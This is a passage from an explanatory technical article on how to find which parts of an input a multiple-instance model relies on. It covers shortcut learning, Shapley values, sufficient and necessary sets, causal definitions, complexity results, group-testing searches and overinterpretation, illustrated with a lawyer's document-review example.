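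In the lawyer's case, suppose every irrelevant document in the training data carries a newsletter banner, and the model learns to flag any document without one. It may flag the right documents for a while, but it flags them because the banner is missing, not because of any passage they contain. Someone could also hide a document from the model by pasting in the banner. Raff and Holt compare this to "good word" attacks, in which harmless content added to a malicious file gets it past antivirus software.

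They ran two more tests in which a positive bag must contain two different kinds of instance, as in the request for documents that mention both a supplier and a payment. In the second test in the table, they again moved the poison. The third has no poison, but its negative test bags contain 35 to 40 instances of one kind, to catch models that count instances instead of checking for both kinds. The figures are AUC on test bags.

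| Model | One kind needed | Both kinds, with poison | Both kinds, with misleading counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (highest score) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| CausalMIL | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MI-Net (embedding pooling) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Attention pooling | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Graph network | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| TransMIL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No model did well on all three tests. Attention pooling relied on the missing poison in the first test but learned the correct rule in the second, so the design allows a model to rely on an absence but does not force it to. mi-Net passed the first test but failed the second. Its failure had a different cause, because its results stayed the same when Raff and Holt removed the poison. A model that takes the highest score of any single instance has no direct way to check for two kinds of instance.

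Passing the first test is weak evidence in a model's favor. A method that gives every instance its bag's label passed with an AUC of 0.998, although it is not designed to follow the OR rule. Raff and Holt stress that their tests can show that a design is faulty but not that it is sound. They also measured performance only on bags, so they did not show that mi-Net or CausalMIL finds the witnesses.

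The highest-score design is safe from this failure because adding a passage can never lower its output. Conjunctive pooling, which Raff and Holt did not test, lacks this protection. A model could give every ordinary passage a score of 1 and the newsletter banner a score of −100. With ten passages and equal weights, a document without the banner would score 1, and a document with it would score about −9. A reader could see from the scores why the model cleared the second document. The model would flag the first because the banner was missing, but a reader could not learn this from its ten identical passage scores.

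### Training attention to find the right parts

Two recent fixes keep attention but train it more directly. In one, Wu and colleagues give each slide's label to the patches with the highest attention in that slide, at first the top 5 percent and later up to 20 percent. They then train the attention network to classify single patches using these labels. Because the network scores each patch from that patch's own features, they argue that the method meets Jang and Kwon's condition.

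They added this step to an existing attention model and measured AUC before and after, on a scale to 100.

| Data | Bags before | Bags after | Instances before | Instances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.4 | 92.5 | 47.6 | 86.5 |
| Colorectal tissue | 99.7 | 100 | 33.8 | 60.5 |
| Camelyon16 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 94.0 |

The gain on Camelyon16 is large. On the colorectal tissue, the model labelled patches poorly even though it labelled bags perfectly, so meeting the condition did not ensure success. The method may also work poorly when witnesses are rare. If only 1 percent of a slide's patches show cancer, the method mislabels at least four fifths of the top 5 percent.

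Chraki and colleagues address another weakness of attention weights, which is that they do not show evidence against a label. CAR-MIL trains a second set of weights to stay close to the first while giving less support to the correct label. Instances favored by the second set count as evidence against that label. On bags labelled by whether they contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, ordinary attention and CAR-MIL both scored 86.8 at finding supporting digits. On a measure that averages supporting and opposing evidence, the results were 53.1 for ordinary attention, 76.8 for additive scores and 89.7 for CAR-MIL. This comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary attention, because the researchers treated its low weights as opposing evidence, and a low weight may only mean that a digit is unimportant.

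### Transformers mix the parts before scoring them

A transformer, the kind of network behind TransMIL and modern language models, rebuilds the features at each position from the features at other positions. In simplified form, one layer computes

h′_i = Σ_j w_ij v(h_j),

where v transforms the features and w_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. *EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) points out that a simple form of multiple-instance pooling is a special case of such an attention layer. One function selects an instance, and another supplies the label from it. With a single layer that selects one instance, an investigator can see which instance supplied the label. Stacking layers removes this advantage, because the later layers select among features that are already mixtures.

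Suppose a layer replaces each feature in the three-passage document with the midpoint between it and the document's average, which is 2. The features 0, 2 and 4 become 1, 2 and 3. If the model then uses instance pooling, the greeting gets a score of 1, or 7 percent of the total, although its original feature was 0. After a second such layer, its share is 18 percent. The scores still add up exactly to the output, but they now belong to positions in the network instead of passages in the document. Real transformers learn how much to mix and also pass along each position's earlier features, so the mixing may be weaker or stronger than in this example.

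Classifying before pooling therefore makes a transformer readable only if the parts are still separate when the model classifies them. In Wu and colleagues' full system, transformer layers compute a slide's label, while a separate attention network scores single patches. Those scores may accurately show where the tumor is, but the system does not add them up to get the slide's label. A pathologist could use them to find relevant tissue without learning which tissue the label relied on.

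The time-series models of Early and colleagues also mix instances, but their convolutional layers combine each time point only with its neighbors, so a point's score describes a window around it. If the window is short compared with the series, an investigator can still tell roughly where the evidence is. In a transformer that lets every position draw on every other, a score isn't limited to such a window.

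In most language models, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. If the lawyer's document goes in as one text, the features at passage 1 reflect only that passage, while those at passage 10 can reflect all ten. A high score at the footer might therefore come from the passage about the payment. Jang and Kwon identified this problem in recurrent networks, and in these language models it recurs in every layer.

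A company that wants a reliable highlight can run the model on each passage separately and flag the document if the highest score passes a cut-off. But the model then cannot connect "go ahead as we agreed" to a payment described two passages earlier, and it would miss a document that is responsive only when two passages are read together. The company could use longer passages that keep related text together, but the lawyer would then have more highlighted text to read.

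## What counts as the decisive part when several parts suffice or only work together?

Even someone who knows how a model responds to every combination of passages may be unable to say which one it relied on. Suppose passage 4 of the lawyer's document describes the disputed payment, and passage 8 is a reply that quotes the description. The model flags the document if either passage is present. Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so a lawyer who tests one passage at a time would conclude that the model relied on neither. But deleting both stops the model from flagging the document. More runs of the model won't show which passage it relied on until the lawyer decides what "relied on" means.

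Such repetition is common. Email threads quote earlier messages, and documents retrieved for the same query are likely to overlap (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026).

### Sufficient and necessary sets

It helps to ask about sets of passages instead of single ones. A set is *sufficient* if keeping it preserves the output no matter which other passages are deleted. A set is *necessary* if removing it while keeping everything else changes the output. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient, and a necessary set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also necessary.

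*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Together, those two features are sufficient for the rejection, whatever else the paper contains. If there is no other reason to reject the paper, each feature is also necessary, so the author can avoid rejection by either shortening the paper or enlarging the font.

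The earlier request for documents that mention both a supplier and a payment can have more than one minimal sufficient set and more than one minimal necessary set. Suppose passage 2 names the supplier, and passages 8 and 9 each describe the payment. The minimal sufficient sets are {2, 8} and {2, 9}, and the minimal necessary sets are {2} and {8, 9}. Passage 8 is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes working out the status of such factors as a key challenge for theories of causation.

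Every sufficient set shares at least one passage with every necessary set. If the two had no passage in common, deleting the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place, and the output would have to both change and stay the same.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove a stronger result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), using a 1980s theorem about diagnosing faults. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every minimal necessary set, and the same holds with "sufficient" and "necessary" exchanged. In the example, a set that overlaps with both {2} and {8, 9} must contain passage 2 and at least one of passages 8 and 9. Anyone with the complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other.

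A passage therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal necessary set (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). So the passages that matter at all are always the same under both approaches, even though the two approaches group them differently.

### One score per passage

Many attribution methods give each passage its own score. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. To compute it, we start with an empty document, add the passages one at a time in random order, and record how much each one changes the model's score. A passage's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

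*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The passages' values add up to the difference between the model's scores for the full document and for the empty one. Interchangeable passages get equal values, and a passage that never changes the score gets zero. If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each passage's value is the sum of its values for those two models.

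Let v(S) be the model's score when it sees only the passages in S. With two passages, A and B, the Shapley value of A is

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)].

The first bracket is what A contributes alone, and the second is how far the score drops when A is deleted from the full document. The table shows both numbers for three rules, where a flagged document scores 1 and any other scores 0. The figures for B are the same.

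| Rule | Score with A and B | Score with A alone | Drop when A is deleted | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each of the two passages a score of one half under both OR and AND, so the scores don't show which case applies. The same is true of any method whose scores add up to the output and are equal for interchangeable passages. The difference matters to the lawyer because, if passage A turns out to be confidential legal advice and the company blacks it out, the model still flags the document under OR but clears it under AND.

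Suppose a model flags a document when its accounts do not balance. Passage A records a payment out, and passage B records the same amount coming back. The decision is an exclusive-or of the two passages, because the model flags the document only if exactly one of them is present. When both are present, each gets a Shapley value of zero, the same as a greeting that never affects the output, although deleting either passage would change the output.

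This case also shows why the definition of a sufficient set covers every combination of the other passages. Deleting both A and B leaves the output at 0, so comparing only the full and empty documents would make the empty set look sufficient. But {A} is necessary, and the empty set shares no passage with it. Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem may therefore not hold if we test a set only by deleting everything else at once.

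Repetition can make Shapley values misleading. If passage 2 names the supplier and only one passage describes the payment, each gets 1/2. With two descriptions, passage 2 gets 2/3 and each description gets 1/6. If nine emails quote the description, passage 2 gets 0.9 and each email gets about 0.01. Someone who read only the highest-ranked passage might think the payment hardly mattered, although the model would clear the document if every description of the payment were removed.

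Let A and B equal 1 when the corresponding passage is present and 0 when it isn't. The score is A + B − AB under OR, AB under AND, and A + B − 2AB under exclusive-or. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the passages in it, a theorem that *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) credits to John Harsanyi. Passage A therefore gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under OR, 1/2 under AND, and 1 − 1 = 0 under exclusive-or. The coefficient of AB, which is −1, 1 or −2, distinguishes the three rules, but the Shapley value doesn't report it separately.

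*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension that adds scores for pairs and larger groups. But scores for pairs can mislead too. Suppose a model flags a document if at least half of its passages contain a warning sign. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) shows that the Shapley interaction index, a standard pairwise score, is zero for every pair of passages. Two warning signs reinforce each other when the document needs two more to reach the threshold, and they duplicate each other when it needs only one. The index averages over both cases, and they cancel out.

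The same index can also be nonzero for two parts that interact only in combination with a third. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) considers an exclusive-or of three inputs and replaces removed inputs with random values. Knowing any two of the inputs then doesn't help predict the output, yet the index for each pair is 1/4 or −1/4.

### Overdetermined causes

The same problem arises in legal and philosophical accounts of causation. The usual legal test is the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives. Without fire A, fire B would have burned it down anyway, so fire A fails the test, though most people would call it the cause.

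Philosophers call this case *preemption*, because fire A took effect before fire B could. In *overdetermination*, both processes take effect together, as when two children's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, thought people had no clear judgments about such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

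Halpern and Pearl repair the but-for test by applying it under a contingency. If fire B had never started, the house would have survived without fire A, so fire A counts as a cause. But the same reasoning would make fire B a cause too, so the theory has to restrict which contingencies count. This restriction has been revised twice. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the latest version, which lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were.

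Halpern compares the three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causality on a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both (AND), every version counts each as a cause. If either was enough (OR), the two earlier versions still count each as a cause, but under the modified version only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Unlike the Shapley value, the modified version therefore distinguishes OR from AND.

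For a model described only by its passages and its output, the modified definition adds little to the but-for test. An investigator who deletes some passages and leaves the rest is already holding the other passages as they were. A cause is then a minimal necessary set.

The definition adds more when the description includes steps inside the system. Suppose the company's software scores passages in order and stops at the first responsive one. It flags the lawyer's document at passage 4 and never reaches passage 8. Deletion tests give the same results as for any OR rule, because without passage 4 the software would have gone on to passage 8. But if we remove passage 4 while holding fixed that passage 8 was never scored, the flag disappears. Passage 4 is therefore a cause, while passage 8 is not even part of one. There is a definite answer to which passage the software relied on, but finding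 it requires seeing the intermediate steps.

The case is less clear when a model outputs its highest passage score. If passage 4 scores 0.9, passage 8 scores 0.8, and any score above 0.5 triggers a flag, either passage is enough for the flag. Philosophers discuss a similar example in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers, who obey whoever ranks higher, advance. Lewis later proposed that something is a cause if small changes to it would change the effect. By that definition the major's order is the cause, and so, by analogy, is passage 4. This explains the score of 0.9 but not the flag, because passage 8 would still trigger the flag if passage 4 were removed.

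### Objections to Halpern and Pearl's account

Whether something counts as a cause under the definition depends on which variables one includes. In Halpern's forest example, where either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, the match is part of a cause. If one adds variables for whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the match becomes a cause in its own right. If one adds only the variable for "the match alone", the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern considers this a strength because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. VanderWeele (2009), in *Criteria for the characterization of token causation*, objects that the definition finds the right cause only after those who proposed it have added details of their own choosing to the description.

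The objection also applies to neural networks. An investigator can record every number a network computes, which nobody can do for a forest fire, but she still has to decide whether to treat neurons, layers or passages as the variables. Two careful investigators could choose different variables and therefore disagree about passage 8's role. The choice of variables is easier to defend in software that explicitly stops at the first responsive passage.

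In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour object to the modified definition on moral grounds. Suppose a gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, which the reviewers find intolerable. But they accept the same verdict for a machine in which replacing the first faulty component would also correct the second. A neural network is more like the machine. If it copies information from passage 4 to a later position, and either the original or the copy is enough for a flag, then passage 4 is the cause under the definition, which is the answer the lawyer needs.

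### When nothing present is decisive

Sometimes a model's decision relies on the absence of something, as when Raff and Holt's models label an input positive because it lacks a certain item. The but-for test then counts too many things as causes. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, flowers die because a gardener fails to water them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but few people would call her failure to do so a cause.

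When an investigator can only delete passages, the model that flags every document without a newsletter banner will flag whatever remains, even an empty page. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the empty set, no set is necessary, and every Shapley value is zero. These results correctly indicate that no passage caused the flag, but they do not reveal that the missing banner did.

The absence is harder to notice if the model requires both a description of the payment and no banner. If the investigator only deletes passages, passage 4 looks like a complete explanation, because it is both necessary and sufficient for the decision. If she can replace passages with any text, passage 4 is no longer sufficient, because one of the other nine might become a banner. The only sufficient set is then all ten passages, and nine of them matter only because they aren't banners.

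The same happens when a model that follows the OR rule clears a document. If any one passage had been responsive, the output would have changed, so each passage is a necessary set by itself, and only all ten together are sufficient. No single passage led the model to clear the document.

An absence can also overdetermine an output. If the model flags any document that describes the payment or lacks the banner, then deleting passage 4, which describes the payment, has no effect on a document without the banner. The missing banner is enough to trigger the flag, even though no other passage is. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The same equation describes the drinker's survival and the breaking of a bottle hit by two rocks, since either of two conditions is enough for the outcome. Yet people tend to call both rocks causes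 and to deny that the antidote was one.

One response is to count an absence only if the missing thing would normally be there, which covers the gardener's failure to water the plants but not the Queen's. But "normal" probably has no single clear meaning. A banner might be normal in a company's emails because most of them carry one, and a confidentiality notice because company policy requires it.

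In practice, an investigator has to decide in advance which absences to consider. Barceló and colleagues represent an input as a list of features that are each 1 or 0, so a 0 can belong to a sufficient set just as a 1 can. Another explanation in their journal example is that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that cite none of its own articles. This explanation is possible only because somebody included "cites this journal" in the list of features.

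### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

A short explanation is easier to read than a long one, so researchers have studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of models that take yes-or-no features as input. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and decision trees are a special case.

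| Task | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest necessary set | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a linear model, we can rank the features by how far changing each would push the score toward the opposite decision. We then keep features from the top of the list until changing all the rest could not reverse the decision.

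This shortcut fails for a neural network because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. A single combination of values for the remaining features that changes the output shows that a set is not sufficient, but finding one may require trying exponentially many combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient set also requires searching over possible sets. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems would remain hard even with instant answers to NP-complete ones.

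Interactions between just a few features are enough to make a smallest sufficient set hard to find. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks that score each feature separately and add up the scores. For these networks, the number of sufficiency checks needed to find a smallest set is only proportional to the number of features. If the network also scores small groups of features together, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general. The company would face the same trade-off if it had its model read passages together to catch documents that are responsive only because of a combination of passages.

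Finding a minimal sufficient set, one that no longer suffices if any part is removed, is easier than finding the smallest. If a model flags any document containing either passage 5 or both passages 2 and 8, then {2, 8} is minimal, but {5} is smaller. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that finding a minimal set takes a number of checks proportional to the size of the input, though each check on a neural network is a hard problem.

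The difficulty remains under a looser definition, which requires only that the output stay the same with, say, 95 percent probability when the other features vary at random. This definition avoids explanations that include almost the whole input just to rule out bizarre cases. But adding a feature to a set can lower the probability, so a set that qualifies may stop qualifying as it grows. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), finding even a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard for a decision tree. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method for explaining single predictions can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

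These results describe the worst case as inputs grow. An investigator can test all 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted passages in a ten-passage document, but no computer could test every combination for a slide with 1,000 patches.

### Reporting several sets

An input can have several minimal sufficient sets, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that many explanation methods are designed to return only one. In its example, a review has both {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} as minimal sufficient sets. A method called SIS can return several sets, but they cannot overlap, so after finding the first set it would miss the second, which also contains "Tastes". It would miss {2, 9} in the supplier example for the same reason.

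Reporting only one sufficient set can lead to bad decisions. If the investigator tells the lawyer that passage 4 was sufficient and doesn't mention passage 8, the lawyer may expect the document to stop being responsive once he blacks out passage 4. Reporting all the minimal sufficient sets would prevent this mistake. If adding a passage never removes a flag, these sets also determine the model's output for every combination of passages.

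A single decision can have several minimal sets of sufficient features, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that there is only one minimal set if it must be sufficient for every possible input. For a model that computes an OR of two features, that set contains both. This describes the model well enough, but it can't show that either feature alone would have been enough for the document in question.

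The main drawback of reporting the whole family of minimal sufficient sets is that it can be very large. If a model flags any document with at least five warning signs, and a document has one in each of its ten passages, there are 252 such sets. With 30 passages and a threshold of 15, there are about 155 million. A person can summarize these as "any five of the ten" or "any 15 of the 30", just as the supplier example becomes "passage 2 and either 8 or 9". The sets for a neural network may not follow such a simple pattern.

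A shorter report could list the passages that belong to every minimal sufficient set, those that belong to only some, and those that belong to none. This would still distinguish AND, where both passages are in every set, from OR, where each is in only one. But it would not show which passages work together. A document where the sufficient pairs are 2 and 8, and 5 and 9, would get the same report as one where they are 2 and 5, and 8 and 9.

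## How many runs of a trained model does it take to find the decisive part?

Nobody can test every combination of 1,000 patches, but an investigator can use far fewer runs if she knows something about how the model combines the patches. The easiest case is a model that follows the OR rule.

### Running the model on one part at a time

Suppose a model follows the OR rule on every bag, including bags unlike those in its training data. A bag with only one instance is positive exactly when that instance is positive, so

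F({x}) = f(x),

where F is the model's label for a bag and f is its label for an instance. Ten runs on single passages therefore reveal the model's label for each passage, and the OR rule then gives its output for all 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted passages. For a bag of n parts, n runs settle completely what the model relies on. Every passage that the model flags by itself is sufficient for the flag, and the flag disappears only when all of those passages are gone.

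If forks and spoons always appear together, someone who has only labelled pictures cannot tell which one the labels refer to, however many pictures they have. But an investigator who has the trained model can run it on a picture of a fork alone and a picture of a spoon alone.

| Fork alone | Spoon alone | The program relies on |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | the fork |
| negative | positive | the spoon |
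| positive | positive | either one |
| negative | negative | something other than an OR of the two |

These two runs show which part of the picture the model relied on, but not which part was relevant to the label. The investigator still doesn't know whether the person who labelled the pictures was looking for forks or for spoons.

She can also check the OR rule with one more run. After testing the ten passages separately, she puts all the passages that the model cleared into one document. If the model flags that document, the model doesn't follow the OR rule. If the model clears the document, the rule may still fail for some other combination.

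### Searching by halves

A thousand runs per slide may be too many if each run is slow or costs money. When few patches are witnesses, the investigator can avoid most of these runs by testing patches in groups. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed it in 1943, when the US army was screening large numbers of recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood from many men and test the mixture once, and a negative result cleared all of them.

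For a model that follows the OR rule, the investigator can search a slide like this:

1. Run the model on all the patches. If it doesn't flag them, stop.
2. Run it on half of the patches. If it flags that half, keep it. Otherwise keep the other half, which must contain a witness and needs no run of its own.
3. Repeat step 2 on whatever is left until only one patch remains. That patch is a witness.
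4. Set it aside and start again with all the other patches.

Ten halvings are enough to find one witness among 1,000 patches, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If there are five witnesses, the search takes at most 5 × 10 runs for the halvings and 6 runs for step 1, or 56 in total.

Most of the runs in step 1 are wasted because a slide that still has several witnesses is certain to be positive. An investigator who expects about five witnesses can divide the slide into five groups of 200 and search each separately. Finding a witness in a group of 200 takes at most eight halvings, so the total falls to 50 runs.

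No procedure can do much better. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 patches out of 1,000, and each must lead to a different series of outputs. With T yes-or-no outputs there are only 2^T possible series, so T must be at least

log₂ C(1000, 5) ≈ 42.9,

which means 43 runs. With only 40 runs, no procedure can have more than about a 13 percent chance of finding the right five, if every set of five is equally likely.

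| Procedure | Most runs needed for 5 witnesses among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Each patch separately | 1,000 |
| Dorfman's method: groups of 14, then each patch in the flagged groups | 142 |
| Repeated halving | 56 |
| Five groups of 200, then halving | 50 |
| Theoretical minimum | 43 |

Dorfman's method takes more runs but only two rounds, and the investigator can do all the runs in a round at the same time. She can even plan every run in advance if she accepts a small chance of error. Aldridge and colleagues report that the best such plans need hardly more runs than halving when inputs are very large and witnesses are rare enough.

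Group testing stops saving runs when witnesses are common. If at least 36.9 percent of the parts are witnesses, no procedure that always finds them all can guarantee fewer runs than testing each part separately. Group testing therefore wouldn't help with a document that discusses the disputed payment from beginning to end.

### Wrong and random outputs

Halving is fragile because a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. Some language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. If each answer has an 11 percent chance of being wrong, a search that needs ten correct answers in a row succeeds only 31 percent of the time. Running the model five times at each step and taking the majority answer raises this to about 89 percent, but the search then takes 50 runs instead of 10.

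Cleverer plans need less repetition, but there is a limit to how much less. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others, a run provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits of information, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.11 this is half a bit, so the minimum for five witnesses doubles from 43 runs to about 86. For ρ = 0.01 it rises only to about 47.

Repeating a run doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, as most classifiers do. In blood tests, many negative samples can dilute one positive sample until the test misses it. A model that averages over its instances has the same weakness. Suppose it flags a slide when it classifies at least 0.5 percent of the patches as cancerous, and 5 patches out of 1,000 meet that description. Halving finds one of them, because at least one half always has a share of 0.5 percent or more. But the remaining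 slide has 4 out of 999, or about 0.4 percent, so the model clears it and the search ends with four cancerous patches missing. Testing each patch separately would have found all five.

### When parts work together

Halving can pick out an irrelevant passage when a model needs two passages together. Suppose a model flags the lawyer's document because passage 2 names a supplier and passage 8 describes a payment. The investigator runs passages 1 to 5 and gets no flag, so she concludes that the witness is in passages 6 to 10. She then runs passages 6 and 7 together, passage 8 alone and passage 9 alone. None of these runs produces a flag, which leaves passage 10, the footer, even though the model doesn't rely on it at all. Running the footer alone would have exposed the mistake, so it is worth doing one more run on whatever a search finds.

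A better search exists if the model is *monotone*, meaning that adding a part never removes a flag. OR and AND are monotone, and so is any rule that requires a minimum number of warning signs. The simplest method is to delete the passages one at a time and put back any passage whose deletion removes the flag. After n runs, the remaining passages are a minimal sufficient set. One pass is enough because a passage needed for the flag will still be needed after further deletions. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) credits this method to Dana Angluin.

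*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) reaches the same result with fewer runs. In the example, the first seven passages produce no flag but the first eight do, so the investigator keeps passage 8. She can find this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths instead of trying each one. She then includes passage 8 in every run and searches again from the start of the document. This time she has to add the first two passages to get a flag, so she keeps passage 2. Passages 2 and 8 produce a flag by themselves, so the search ends. For a slide with 1,000 patches and a decision that depends on two of them together, this takes about 22 runs.

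The search returns only one set, which depends on the order in which it goes through the passages. If passage 9 also describes the payment, the search finds {2, 8} when it starts from the top of the document and {2, 9} when it starts from the bottom.

Finding the smallest sufficient set can take far more runs. Gupta and Manoj describe a monotone model that flags every input with more than k parts, no input with fewer, and only one input with exactly k. An investigator can find that one only by trying sets of k parts, and must try at least half of the C(n, k) possible sets from n parts to have an even chance of finding it. For 5 parts out of 1,000, that is about 4 trillion runs.

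Blanc and colleagues prove that if the model isn't monotone or the investigator can't choose the inputs, the number of runs can grow like 2^k, where k is the largest number of parts needed to fix the model's output on any input. As an example of the second case, suppose a model raises a flag only when it sees 20 particular passages together, and the investigator can only observe it on random selections that include each passage half of the time. About one selection in a million contains all 20, so she would rarely see a flag.

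Many real models are not monotone. For example, adding healthy patches can remove the flag in the model that averages over patches, and a model that clears any document with a newsletter banner isn't monotone either. *MiSS* (2026), a method for finding minimal sufficient sets in 3D scans and other point clouds, assumes that adding points to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. An investigator can look for violations of this assumption but can't rule them out without trying every combination.

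### What to put in place of a missing part

Even when a model can run on a single passage, it may treat that passage differently than it would in a document. In the earlier three-passage example with attention pooling, the greeting, the meeting note and the payment passage have features 0, 2 and 4, and the model squares their weighted average. The full document scores 6.25. Suppose any score above 3.5 triggers a flag. The meeting note alone scores 4, enough to trigger the flag, because a lone passage gets all the weight. In the document, however, the note lowers the score, since deleting it raises the score to 7.1. Testing the note alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it contributed to the document's flag.

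Many models can't accept a shorter input. A network for photographs expects a fixed number of pixels, so an investigator has to replace any she removes. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, compared several replacements, including the feature's average value and a value drawn from other examples. For a linear model, these two change the output by the same amount on average, and the researchers found roughly the same for the neural networks they tested. Filling the gaps with zeros affected predictions more, which suggests that the zeros carried information for the model.

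Replacing a feature with its average can still give the opposite result from replacing it with a random draw. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of all documents and 1 in the other half, and the model outputs the square of the feature. The output is then 1 for every real document. Replacing the feature with its average, 0, changes the output to 0, so the feature looks decisive. But using a value drawn from another document never changes the output, so the feature looks irrelevant. The average is misleading here because no real document has the value 0.

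There are more ways to remove a passage from text. Deleting it moves the later passages up, which can matter if the model uses their positions. Replacing it with a mask marker keeps the positions the same, but only some language models learned in training what such a marker means. A passage from another document looks natural in its place but adds new content. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that there is no consensus on how to remove tokens. Their method instead reduces a token's influence gradually.

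The best replacement for a passage depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the lawyer plans to black out the passage, she should run the model on the document with it blacked out. If she wants to know what the model would have done had the sender never written the passage, she should delete it. She can't infer either result with certainty from the other.

### Sufficient input subsets and overinterpretation

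Carter and colleagues designed their method for models that might not be monotone and whose parts might interact. Let f(x_S) be the model's score when the investigator keeps the parts in S and masks everything else, and let τ be the score needed for the decision. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set S with f(x_S) ≥ τ. (This is weaker than the earlier definition of a sufficient set, because it considers only the case in which everything else is masked at once.)

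To find one subset, the investigator repeatedly masks whichever remaining part lowers the score least, until she has masked everything. She then restores parts in reverse order until the score reaches τ. To look for another, she masks that subset and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when the score for the remaining parts is below τ.

In the earlier example, the model outputs its highest passage score, passage 4 scores 0.9, passage 8 scores 0.8, and the cut-off is 0.5. The search masks passage 4 last, so the first subset is {4}. With passage 4 removed, it finds {8} and then stops. The method can return nothing if a fully masked input gets the same decision, as it would from a model that flags every document without a banner.

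The search takes many runs because each step tries every remaining part. For 1,000 parts, finding the first subset takes about 500,000 runs, compared with 22 when a monotone model's decision depends on two parts. No single part of the resulting subset is unnecessary, but a smaller subset may exist.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to networks trained on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. They kept only the 5 percent of pixels in each picture that the search masked last. One network classified 92.5 percent of these reduced pictures correctly, the same share as for full pictures, and was slightly more confident on average. It did no better than guessing when given a random 5 percent of the pixels. Four people shown pictures reduced in the same way as the first set classified only 19 percent correctly.

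The researchers call this *overinterpretation*, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that make no sense to people. They also found it on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. There they used gradients, which estimate every pixel's effect at once, instead of testing pixels one by one. A standard network needed an average of only 9 percent of a picture to be at least 90 percent confident. Many of those pixels lay along the borders, away from the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

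A picture missing 95 percent of its pixels is so unlike the training data that the network's confidence may mean little. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks correctly classified about 92.5 percent of test pictures reduced in the same way, so the pixels do contain information about the class. But some of that information may come from the selection itself, because the first network's prediction determined which pixels stayed, and their arrangement could reveal that prediction to a new network. Networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem, and they still got about 50 percent right, five times the rate for guessing.

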